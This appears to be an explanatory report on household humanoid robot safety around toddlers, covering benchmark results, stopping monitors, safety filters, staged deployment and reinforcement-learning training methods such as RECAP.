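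As the robot returns with the second mug, the girl runs out from behind the sofa, 1.2 metres in front of it. If she runs at 1.5 m/s and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, they will meet in 0.6 seconds. Both the rough stop and the gentle stop in the water experiment took longer than that. Even if the robot were already standing still, she would reach it in 0.8 seconds. The best chance to prevent a scald came earlier, when the robot could have used a lidded cup or left the tea in the kitchen.

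### Where the 88% failure rate comes from

Humanoids fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. The figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which says that the best team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its tasks in full. Ticong counts the remaining 87.6% as failures and rounds the figure to 88%.

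The challenge was a simulation, so no physical robot failed. The simulated robot had two arms on a wheeled base and was not a walking humanoid. Another benchmark, RLBench, is also a simulation, with much shorter tasks. Ticong contrasts the 89.4% success rate on RLBench with the challenge result as if the first represented the laboratory and the second the living room.

*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning policy, which attempted 50 chores that required two arms and movement around a house. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) explains that a run counted as a full success only if it met every goal condition, and otherwise earned credit for the share it met. The winner scored 26% with partial credit included.

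The 2026 challenge was harder. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 100 chores and that the time limit fell from twice the length of the average human demonstration to one and a half times. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues finished ninth, and second place went to He and colleagues. The Shanghai laboratory reported results on the challenge's public test cases and also tried its basic policy on physical robots.

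| System | Test | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 simulated chores, private cases | 12.4% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 | 100 simulated chores | 27.3% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | 100 simulated chores, private cases | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, full system | 100 simulated chores, public cases | 45.4% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, basic policy | 12 physical tabletop tasks | 57.9% |

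The 88% figure is therefore out of date even for simulations. On private test cases, the failure rate fell to about 59% within a year, even though the test was harder. General-purpose AI models are also beginning to help. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 chores. It earned a partial-credit score of 0.639, while their learned policy earned 0.108. This approach can be very slow, though. He and colleagues cite another system built on Astra that averaged more than 400 minutes per chore, including preparation.

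The physical trials took place in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each task. A widely used older policy, π0.5, succeeded in 26.7% of attempts. Robots can do much better at narrower jobs, as Sunday's laundry trial suggests.

These percentages count only the goal conditions a robot meets, so they don't measure danger. A robot that knocks over a baby while delivering a hot drink may get full marks, while one that stops in the hallway with a basket of laundry fails the task without hurting anyone. Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe noncompletion" for a task that ends unfinished but without harm, and they want tests to record it separately from dangerous failures and needless refusals.

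ResponsibleRobotBench, which the Stanford report also covers, is closer to a safety test. It has 23 tasks with electrical, fire, chemical and human-related hazards, and a run succeeds only if the robot completes the task safely. The best score was 0.64, from GPT-4o, an old model. The score doesn't distinguish dangerous runs from those that were merely incomplete, because both count as failures.

Better performance can even increase the danger. A robot that can't pick up a full saucepan will never carry one past a child.

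### Protective layers and their limits

**Banned tasks and places.** The simplest protection is to forbid a dangerous job, such as carrying hot drinks, or to keep the robot out of the nursery. A ban enforced by a separate program works even when the learned policy makes a bad choice. However, someone must have anticipated the hazard, and the robot must correctly identify the object or room. A ban doesn't help when a child introduces the hazard, for example by dragging a toy on a string into the robot's path.

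The ban also needs protection from other instructions. Tsai and colleagues note that current vision-language-action models generally do not distinguish a homeowner's standing rule from a guest's request. Putting the rule at the start of the model's instructions is not enough, because the model may still treat it like any other text. They propose a separate input for safety requirements and an external check on who may change them. Frequent requests from a young child would be a good test of such a system.

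**Detecting people and slowing down.** Factories use a formula for how far a protective sensor must be from a dangerous machine. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August study from Siemens, apply it to a humanoid:

$$S = KT + C$$

Here $S$ is the minimum distance, $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ is the time from detection to standstill, and $C$ allows for how far a body part can pass the sensor before being detected. The standard sets $K$ at 1.6 m/s for a walking person. Ding and colleagues put $T$ at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, so $KT$ alone is about 1.76 metres.

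If the robot is also walking, its movement adds to the distance. At NEO's listed speed of 1.4 m/s, it could cover another 1.5 metres in 1.1 seconds, for a total of about 3.3 metres. At 0.3 m/s, the total would be 2.1 metres. Slowing down helps, but even a very slow robot needs well over 1.5 metres of warning because a running child can cover that distance in the same time, and few living rooms have that much clear view around every sofa and doorway.

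This layer depends on the robot seeing the child in time and predicting the child's path correctly. Pagliarani and colleagues list blocked views, wrong predictions of human movement and delayed feedback among the ways such protection can fail. They also warn that a robot that relies only on avoiding people may stop too often to be of much use. At home, that would happen just when a family most wants help.

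A semantic check uses a language or vision model to decide whether an action makes sense in its surroundings. In experiments that Tsai and colleagues describe, one such system limited a robot arm's motion differently when the arm held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge. The system also blocked the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

The check can only be as reliable as the model's understanding of the scene. Google DeepMind tested this understanding with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based on records of real injuries and industrial safety rules. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) summarises the results. When models had to reason about a robot's physical limits, physics and images together, every model violated at least 30% of the constraints. Models did worse with video than with text, and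 small models that could run on the robot did much worse than large ones. Extra training on written safety reasoning improved the results considerably, and newer models may do better still.

A 30% violation rate on a deliberately difficult test shows that a model's approval is weak evidence of safety, though it does not mean that 30% of a robot's actions would be dangerous. Tests of a four-legged robot support this conclusion. Tsai and colleagues report that, in 30 trials of a system that inferred safety rules from camera images, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or drawing a boundary in the wrong place. The robot respected boundaries when they were correct.

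A rule can also be clear and easy to check but still too weak. Odinokov and Yavorskiy imagine a humanoid in a kindergarten that must place every object at least 10 cm from the edge of a table. This protects against a child bumping the table, but a toddler standing at a low table can easily reach further than 10 cm, so the rule would not make a hot drink safe. An ordinary camera also cannot detect some dangers. For example, a hot glass can look like a cold one.

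**A safety filter.** A safety filter is a separate program that checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks unsafe ones. One common method uses a control barrier function, $h(x)$, which is positive when the robot's state $x$ is safe and zero at the limit. The filter permits only movements that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. The condition ensures that $h(t) \geq h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$. If $h$ starts out positive, it can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

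For example, suppose that a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a child. If $d$ is the distance between them, then $h = d - 0.5$. When the robot approaches a child who is standing still, $h$ falls at the robot's speed $v$, so the condition becomes

$$v \leq \alpha(d - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 metres away, 0.5 m/s from 1 metre and 0.1 m/s from 0.6 metres. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter allows it at 2 metres but cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 1 metre.

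Now suppose the child runs towards the robot at 1 m/s. At a distance of 1 metre, the limit becomes $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ m/s, so the robot must back away at 0.5 m/s. If a wall blocks its retreat, the robot cannot meet the limit. If the distance reading is also 0.3 seconds old, the child is only 0.7 metres away and the robot should be retreating at 0.8 m/s.

The guarantee therefore depends on accurate and recent measurements, a good model of how the child and robot move, and enough room and motor power to respond. The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, which it can't do while balancing or carrying tea. This filter only maintains the robot's distance from the child, so it would allow the robot to pull the lamp cord.

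A filter needs to run more often than the policy receives new images. The policy from Shanghai carries out up to 32 control steps before it receives new images, which takes slightly more than one second at 30 steps a second, the rate of the challenge's recordings. The system can interrupt the sequence, but only if its monitoring detects a problem.

**A trusted backup controller.** The robot can hand over to a simpler backup controller that engineers have tested thoroughly, instead of correcting individual movements. Before each action, a program predicts where the action would leave the robot and checks whether the backup could still bring it to a safe state from there. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The learned policy can be as complicated as needed because the protection doesn't depend on understanding it.

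The prediction must hold for the robot's current load, floor and surroundings. A backup tested with an empty container may spill a full one. It may also swerve away from one child and into another if the check omits the second.

A remote human operator can often recognise odd situations that confuse software, such as a cord around a pitcher, but is most useful when there is time to think. Larchenko and colleagues gave their policy the same controls that a remote operator uses, which would let someone take over smoothly mid-task.

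A remote operator has too little time to stop the robot when a child moves suddenly. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the robot begins braking one second after the child moves. A toddler running at 1.5 m/s covers 1.5 metres in that time. The operator must also be watching the right camera, which is less likely if one person supervises several robots.

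A lost connection removes this layer, so the robot needs a safe response of its own. Ding and colleagues cut the connection to a humanoid in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out rare failures.

The failure rates of safety layers can be multiplied only if the layers' mistakes are independent. Three layers that each missed one danger in ten would then together miss only one in a thousand. But if a laundry basket blocks a camera that all the layers use, the person detector, the semantic check, the safety filter and the remote operator may all miss the same child. If a blocked camera caused all of them to fail in 5% of dangerous encounters, adding more programs that use that camera could not bring the failure rate below 5%. A separate sensor near the floor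 might help more than another check on the same images. Soft surfaces also help, because they work even when no program has detected the child.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

An emergency stop on a factory machine usually cuts the power. A fixed arm then brakes or coasts to a stop, and it needs neither electricity nor working software to stay there. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that a robot can reach and hold without endangering anyone.

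A two-legged humanoid's software must keep measuring the body's tilt and adjusting the joints even when the robot is standing still. Cutting the power mid-step makes the robot fall, possibly onto the child the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues call the mismatch between this behaviour and existing safety methods the "fail-passive gap".

To locate the gap, they built a work cell, three metres by one and a half, in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picked up and moved a small cube. A light curtain covered the open side. If someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety computer sent the robot a stop command by radio. Existing methods can assess the sensors and the safety computer, but not yet the last part of the chain, in which the robot's balancing software must bring it to a standstill.

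Ding and colleagues compare this with a conventional Siemens emergency stop, in which two electrical switches cut the power. Its complete chain has an estimated dangerous failure rate of $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, or about one dangerous failure every 136 million hours. Nobody has established a corresponding rate for the humanoid.

The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall. In a kitchen, a toddler may be sitting where the foot needs to land. The industrial cell prevents this by keeping people out.

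### Predicting whether a safe stop is still possible

A monitor can estimate, many times a second, the chance that the robot could still stop safely. If that chance becomes too low, the robot can stop before it reaches a state from which it would fall.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to predict whether a G1 humanoid carrying objects between two places could stop safely. They reproduced moments from the robot's normal work in a simulator and triggered a stop from each. They labelled a moment safe if the simulated robot reached a stable standing posture without falling or hitting anything. They trained a neural network to predict these labels, then collected more examples of the kinds of moments it had misclassified.

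On new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but only 70.0% of the safe ones. The other 30% would be false alarms that stop the robot unnecessarily. A stricter threshold catches more unsafe moments but raises more false alarms. In one simulation, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe moments but recognised only 62.1% of safe ones.

The monitor also becomes less reliable when conditions differ from its training data. When Sun and colleagues increased the floor friction in simulation, the share of unsafe moments the monitor caught fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet gripped instead of slipping slightly, and it tripped in ways absent from the training data. Friction can vary within a home too, where tiles, carpet and a wet bathroom floor may be only a few steps apart.

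The stopping movement can be dangerous too. In this system, the robot ends up standing with both arms raised alongside its body, and the stopping controller does not account for the robot's surroundings. Most of the unsafe stops in the simulations happened when the upper body hit something while the legs stayed in place. The arms could hit a toddler next to the robot.

A miss rate below 1% meets SIL 2, an industrial safety level, only if the safeguard has to act about once a year or less. If the safeguard must act often, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which accuracy on a set of test moments cannot establish. Sun and colleagues' argument that catching more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2 is therefore too generous for a home robot. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, conclude that it can reduce the risk but does not supply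 the evidence needed for certification.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, September 2026) describes a monitor that works across different tasks. One network estimates the probability that the robot's stopping controller will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to a fall it can't recover from. The robot attempts to stop upright only if both networks give good readings five times in a row, which takes about a tenth of a second. Because the check runs continuously, those readings are already available when the stop command arrives.

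In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that began from a wide range of human movements. When the robot was walking or running before the command, it fell in 2.1% of attempts. In a separate test, the monitor wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed and rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 that would have succeeded. On movements unlike its training data, it wrongly approved 2.8% to 18.5% of failures, depending on the version and how strict the rule was.

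The researchers then tested five movements on a physical G1, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of each. The robot fell in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest movement and in one to three of 30 attempts at each of the easiest three. The monitor had ranked the hardest movement correctly, so a robot could use the monitor's estimate to avoid such movements near people.

When the monitor predicts that an upright stop will fail, the robot switches to a mode in which its joints resist motion to damp the fall. This may be better than trying to stay upright. But the networks receive only joint readings, body tilt and rotation, not camera images, so they cannot direct the fall away from a child.

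### What wheels change

A robot on a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of this problem because it can brake, cut the power and stay upright without any software. For this reason, Ding and colleagues count driverless factory vehicles among the machines that existing methods can certify.

It can still tip over if it is tall or brakes too hard. Suppose that its centre of mass is 60 cm above the floor and 25 cm behind the front wheels. It starts to tip forward when its deceleration exceeds

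$$a = g\,\frac{0.25}{0.60} \approx 4.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Braking from 1 m/s at that limit would take about a quarter of a second and 12 cm. A heavy pan held out in front would move the centre of mass forward and lower the limit, and a full mug would spill well before the robot tipped. The base needs to allow for what the arms carry, but designers can calculate and test this much more easily than they can test a balancing policy in every phase of a step.

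Cutting the power can be the wrong response even for a robot on wheels. If the arm has pinned a child's finger against a drawer, brakes that lock the joints when the power is cut will keep the finger trapped. If the joints have no brakes, the arm may drop. A home robot therefore needs a way to release what it is pressing on before it shuts down, and a parent needs to be able to push the arm away by hand.

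Legs have advantages, especially on stairs and in homes with raised thresholds. But on a single floor, a wheeled robot can do much of the same work with laundry, dishes and toys, without the danger of falling on a child if its balancing software fails.

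## How robots could learn in lower-risk places first

No combination of padding, filters and wheels catches every faulty movement, so it matters where a robot makes its early mistakes. A dropped pan that would dent the floor in a warehouse may hit a two-year-old in a family kitchen. Staged deployment means using a robot in lower-risk settings first and moving it to riskier ones only after it meets conditions its maker set in advance.

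### From the laboratory to a room with a child

A company could order the stages by how much danger they pose to small children:

| Setting | Who could get hurt | What a failure costs | What the company can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trained staff, who can stay out of reach | Broken objects and repairs | Thousands of attempts at chosen tasks, including staged faults |
| Factory or warehouse | Adult workers with safety training | Damaged goods, a stopped line or an injured worker | Wear and faults over long shifts, but few kinds of object |
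| Laundromats, offices and empty hotel rooms | Staff and sometimes customers | Ruined clothes, a damaged room or a hurt adult | Household chores with many strangers' belongings |
| Homes without children | Adults who agreed to it, their visitors and pets | Damage, burns or falls | Many layouts, kinds of furniture and objects |
| Family homes while the children are out | Adults, and children who come home to a hazard | The same, plus delayed harm to a child | Toys, cots, stair gates and a family's usual mess |
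| A room with a small child in it | A child who cannot judge the danger | Possibly a serious injury | How the child and the robot react to each other |

A robot can endanger children even if it only works while they are out. It may tidy an empty kitchen at noon and leave a knife near the edge of the counter, where a toddler can reach it later that day. Children also sometimes come home early. The robot therefore needs to check the room before it finishes and stop when the front door opens.

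A robot can be at different stages for different chores. It might fold laundry in a room with a child while its maker is still testing how it handles hot drinks in homes without children. A serious failure at one chore should move the robot back a stage for that chore.

Some companies already use commercial sites in this way. Physical Intelligence (2026), which makes policies for other companies' robots, reports that Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, with remote specialists stepping in when a fold goes wrong. Weave wants to sell the same service to families. Another partner, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in warehouses, where one worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. Robots could also learn in hotel rooms, which have beds, bathrooms and glassware, and staff could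 close the door while the robot worked.

*Fostering Robots* (Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández, 2025) proposes placing robots with host families for a limited time, much as volunteers raise guide-dog puppies. A robot would begin in one room with soft obstacles, move on to several rooms with changing light, and finally do small household projects with tools. It would have to pass a safety check before moving to each new stage. Nobody has tried the scheme yet. The robot's work gets harder with each stage, but the host family could include a toddler from the first day. The scheme would therefore also need conditions about who is at home.

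### How robots learn from their work

At every stage, the company can use the robots' work to improve the policy:

1. The robots work with the current version of the policy.
2. Each robot logs its camera images, joint positions and movements.
3. When a robot gets stuck or starts to make a mess, a person takes over by teleoperation and fixes the problem. The log then contains a recovery from one of the policy's own mistakes.
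4. A person labels each attempt, often simply as a success or a failure.
5. The company retrains the policy on old and new recordings.
6. Engineers test the new version on robots, objects or rooms that supplied no training data.
7. If the new version passes, the company releases it to the robots and the process starts again.

Research teams often release new versions before testing them thoroughly. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent an updated policy to their 16 robots every 50 training steps, which left no time for a full set of tests between updates. This is reasonable when trained staff are standing by, but a family's robot could switch overnight to a policy that has not been fully tested.

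Updates can also make a robot worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with up to 96 robots, retraining on the experience of only eight robots lowered the success rate at two tasks, assembling a stool and packing a phone. More frequent updates did not always help. With 16 robots packing phones, the policy reached 86.7% success when the robots received a new version every 500 training steps, but only 75.0% with a new version every 100 steps.

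A maker could therefore release each new version of the policy in the same stages as the robot itself, first in the laboratory, then in warehouses, then in homes without children. Families with children would wait longer for improvements, but the maker would be more likely to discover a bad update where mistakes do less harm.

### RECAP: training a policy on its own experience

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by attempting a task and receiving a score. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train a vision-language-action model of the same name as the paper.

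The main difficulty is working out which movement caused a good or bad result. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. If training discouraged only the last few movements, it would correct those instead of the way the robot picked up the holder.

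RECAP starts by giving every step of an attempt a reward:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the task succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if the task failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The rewards from any moment to the end of an attempt add up to minus the number of steps remaining if the attempt succeeds, and to a very low total if it fails. A second neural network, the value function $V$, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction.

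The method then calculates the advantage of each movement, which measures how much better or worse things went than the value function had predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps that the calculation looks ahead. Suppose the value function estimates that the robot needs 300 more steps to make the coffee, so $V(o_t) = -300$. The robot spends 50 steps picking up the filter holder. If it gets a good grip and now needs an estimated 200 steps, the advantage is $-50 - 200 + 300 = 50$. If it gets a bad grip and the estimate rises to 400 steps, the advantage is $-150$. The bad grip receives a low score even though the failure comes later.

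Movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. The policy then trains on all the recordings, good and bad, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $I_t$ is the label and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second teaches the policy which movements go with which label. When the robot works, its software always supplies the positive label, so the policy favours the kind of movement that did better than expected.

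Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a stationary two-armed robot that made double espressos, assembled and labeled cardboard boxes, and folded laundry. Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for each task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team measured with a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

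These gains took a modest amount of practice. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, with no human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human help. Boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

In an experiment similar to a safety problem, researchers tried to stop a robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, a mistake it often made. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. A company could try to remove a dangerous habit in the same way if the habit appeared often enough in the recordings and someone labelled it as a failure. But a 3% failure rate would be far too high if each failure involved a child.

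### What the reward leaves out

RECAP's reward counts success and speed, and has no term for a near miss. Suppose a toddler is standing between the robot and the table. Waiting four seconds adds 200 steps to the attempt at this robot's control rate of 50 steps a second, while reaching over the child's head adds none. If both attempts end with the cup on the table, reaching over the child gets the higher advantage, and retraining makes the robot more likely to do it.

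The people who label the attempts could prevent this by marking any movement over a child as a failure. In the espresso test, a spill or a dropped filter holder similarly made the attempt a failure. But the labellers would have to notice every near miss, so it would be better to put the rule in a safety filter that retraining cannot change.

Robots also need to vary their movements when they practice. Amin and colleagues rely on human corrections and randomness in the policy to discover better ways of doing a task. Robots can try these variations in laboratories before the results are used in robots near children.

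### Successors in 2026

Three later systems build on RECAP or outperform it in direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy on eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, cutting fruit for juice and brewing tea with hot water. After four hours of practice on 16 robots, or about 60 robot-hours, it averaged a score of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for RECAP. The long tasks gave partial credit, so the 0.95 average is not the share of tasks completed perfectly.

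*Learning from Fleet Experience* removes the need for human corrections after the initial training. When a robot fails, the software searches other robots' successful attempts for moments that resemble the last few seconds before the failure. It then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. People still have to label each attempt and reset the table.

With the largest group of robots for each of five tasks, this method succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of attempts. The engineers tested each task 120 times on two robots that had supplied no training data. The average success rate was 97.3%, about 11.5 percentage points higher than RECAP's and nearly 17 points higher than that of people controlling the same robots remotely. The engineers used their own version of RECAP with only one round of improvement, which may account for some of the gap between the two methods.

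Physical Intelligence has also trained a single general model partly on recordings from several specialised RECAP policies. *π0.7* (2026) reports that this model matched the success rates of the separate policies. It could also fold laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data, and it succeeded as often as expert human operators who were using those arms for the first time.

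Robots are also learning faster. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot improved at plugging in an Ethernet cable after 15 minutes of practice data, and half of its attempts were then quicker than any of the human demonstrations. The company suggests robots could learn this way during deployment. If a robot's policy changed within minutes in a home with small children, no one would have time to test the new version.

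### Does the experience carry over?

Staged deployment assumes that what a robot learns in a safer place will still help in a family home. *Robot Learning in Homes* (2018), an early test of this assumption, had discouraging results. It trained models to judge whether a robot's grasp would succeed. Models trained only on laboratory data correctly judged 54% to 57% of the grasps recorded in homes, not much better than guessing. The best model trained on home data did about equally well in both places, correctly judging 73% of the home grasps and 71% to 75% of the laboratory ones.

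Newer models transfer better because they combine many kinds of data. *π0.5* (2025) used about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots in around 100 homes, along with data from laboratories, fixed arms and the web. In one experiment, the researchers varied the number of homes and other locations in the final stage of training from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of examples the same. More locations generally led to better results in unfamiliar rooms. With 104 locations, the policy did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. Removing the laboratory data from other robots made the policy significantly worse.

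Training in a wider variety of simulated homes also helps, but only to a limited extent. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained policies in 5, 25 or 2,500 simulated kitchens, then trained them further for a set of new kitchens. Success rates in the new kitchens were 53.3%, 56.7% and 62.4%, respectively, so using 500 times as many kitchens added only about nine percentage points.

Recordings of people can help too. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

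None of these success rates measures safety, and the π0.5 robots had no separate collision detection.

Grasping is the easiest skill to carry over, because a plate has much the same weight and shape in a restaurant as in a home. Similarly, interventions per load fell by half when Physical Intelligence included Weave's laundromat data in its model's early training.

Lessons about hardware reliability also apply in homes. A motor that fails after 500 hours in a warehouse will probably fail after a similar amount of equally hard work in a kitchen. During the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one of the robots had a fault about every 22 minutes. That is roughly one fault per robot every 35 hours, or every two and a half weeks in a home that uses its robot for two hours a day. Many needed only a software restart, but a fleet like this gives engineers plenty of practice at detecting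 faults. The right response may still differ in a home, because a warehouse robot can freeze until a technician arrives, while a home robot may have to let go of a child's sleeve first.

What robots learn about clutter in childless homes only partly applies to homes with small children. Both contain chairs, cables and shoes, but childless homes seldom have a floor covered with toy bricks or a child's step stool in front of the sink. Makers can fill this gap by training robots in family homes while the children are out.

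In lower-risk places, robots could learn only part of how to handle hot food and drinks safely. The robots that brewed tea for Wang and colleagues could learn to pour without spilling in a room full of engineers, but not that someone might be standing under the spout or might grab the cup a minute later.

A robot cannot learn how toddlers behave by working in places without them. Another thousand hours in childless homes would add no examples of a child climbing into the laundry basket. Some lessons from industry could be harmful, because a robot that has spent a year around trained workers may have learned to expect people, including toddlers, to step aside.

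### The case for homes first

1X moved toward home trials early. Oitzman (2024), in *1X unveils NEO Beta*, reports that the company planned to put a limited number of robots in selected homes that year for research and development. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that homes would provide essential feedback. 1X had still done some commercial work first, since NEO built on skills from an earlier wheeled robot, EVE.

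The best argument for this strategy is that homes provide the variety a general-purpose robot needs. A robot that has loaded the same part 30,000 times learns little from loading it again, but the next home may have a drawer that opens differently from any it has seen. Experiments with π0.5 support this, since variety improved the results even when the amount of data stayed the same. Despite its factory work, Figure similarly argues that a robot that can handle the variability of the home should be able to do the widest range of jobs elsewhere.

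A company that plans to sell to families also has a reason to make its robot light and soft from the start. Oitzman lists Figure 02, the model that went to BMW, at 70 kg. Figure says Figure 03 has 9% less mass, which would make it about 64 kg, roughly twice as heavy as NEO. If both fell from the same height, Figure 03 would land with about twice the energy.

### The case for industry first

The best case for starting in industry is Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and ran for over 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment. They had to place the parts to within 5 millimetres in two seconds. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is about 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks.

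This was long enough to show that the forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot and removed both a circuit board and moving cables. A wrist that fails while holding sheet metal can damage a part or hurt a trained worker, but it is much better to discover the fault in a factory than in a home, where the robot might be holding a saucepan above a child.

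The factory also made performance easy to measure. Figure aimed for more than 99% of loads to be correct in each shift, with no human interventions. Its account gives these targets but not how often the robots met them. The robots made about 240 loads of three parts each per shift, so even 99% accuracy would have allowed two or three bad loads per shift.

The main weakness of the BMW evidence is that the robots did only one job in one place. An automatic welding machine took over when they had finished. The next job is somewhat more varied. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that Figure 03 will sort parts into the right order for the production line. That will provide more evidence about its motors and balance, but very little about how it would behave in a nursery.

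The variety found in homes is a good reason to train robots there, but children don't need to be present. Robots can encounter unfamiliar drawers, rugs and dishwashers in homes where only adults live, and real toys in family homes while the children are at nursery. Meanwhile, industrial work can provide experience of long shifts and hardware failures, such as broken robot wrists. A company that uses both settings gets most of the benefits of each before a robot moves near a child.

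### What simulation, dummies and video can supply

Simulation can supply some of the experience with children that robots lack. Odinokov and Yavorskiy propose first listing everyone and everything that needs protection, and then describing how each could be harmed. For each scenario, engineers build a three-dimensional copy of the room and introduce a fault, such as a blocked sensor. Software then produces thousands of versions with different lighting, camera positions and human poses. It can label the dangerous moments automatically because it created the scene.

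The proposal has no experimental results yet. Simulation is useful for events that would be wrong to stage with a real child, such as a fall into the path of a moving robot arm. But simulated children do only what someone programmed them to do, so the training data will leave out any behavior nobody thought of, such as hiding inside the robot's laundry basket.

Engineers can use a physical child dummy to test the whole robot at once. They can put the dummy behind a sofa, pull it across the floor at a toddler's running speed or sit it on a dishwasher door, and repeat the test hundreds of times. They can measure whether the robot detects the dummy and how hard it hits the dummy if it doesn't. A dummy may look quite different from a real child to a camera, though, so the detection rate could be higher or lower than it would be with real children.

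With the parents' permission, a company could run the robot's software on recordings of real toddlers and check how often it detects the child. It could also park a robot in a family home with its motors off and have the policy calculate the movements it would have made. Engineers could then count how many would have gone towards a child.

Only sessions with real children can show how a child reacts to a moving robot. A toddler may chase it, hug its leg or try to feed it, and the robot's response will change what the child does next. In the first sessions, the robot could run at reduced power with empty hands, and an adult could stay close enough to pick up the child.

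### Are the children test subjects?

A company that puts an unproven robot in a room with a two-year-old is testing the robot's safety on the child. The child cannot agree to this, gets little direct benefit and may suffer the worst injury. This is a serious objection to family trials, even if the parents are enthusiastic.

Parents can't give informed permission for an early trial if the company itself has no good estimate of the risk. This makes a trial different from the risks parents already accept for small children, such as car journeys, dogs and stairs. People know roughly how dangerous those things are, whereas the purpose of an early trial is to find out how dangerous the robot is.

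Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. US federal rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission, and the child's agreement if the child is old enough to give it. They also set stricter limits on risk when the child has no prospect of benefiting directly. These rules generally don't bind a company that pays for its own robot trial, but it could follow them voluntarily and have an independent ethics board review the plan.

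Another reply is that if a company skips trials, sells its robot to families and keeps retraining the policy on their data, its customers' children are in effect taking part in a trial with less supervision. An openly declared trial, with staff present and a limit on what the robot may do, would protect them better. This is a strong argument against selling too early, but it justifies a trial only after the company has learned what it can from dummies, video and homes without children.

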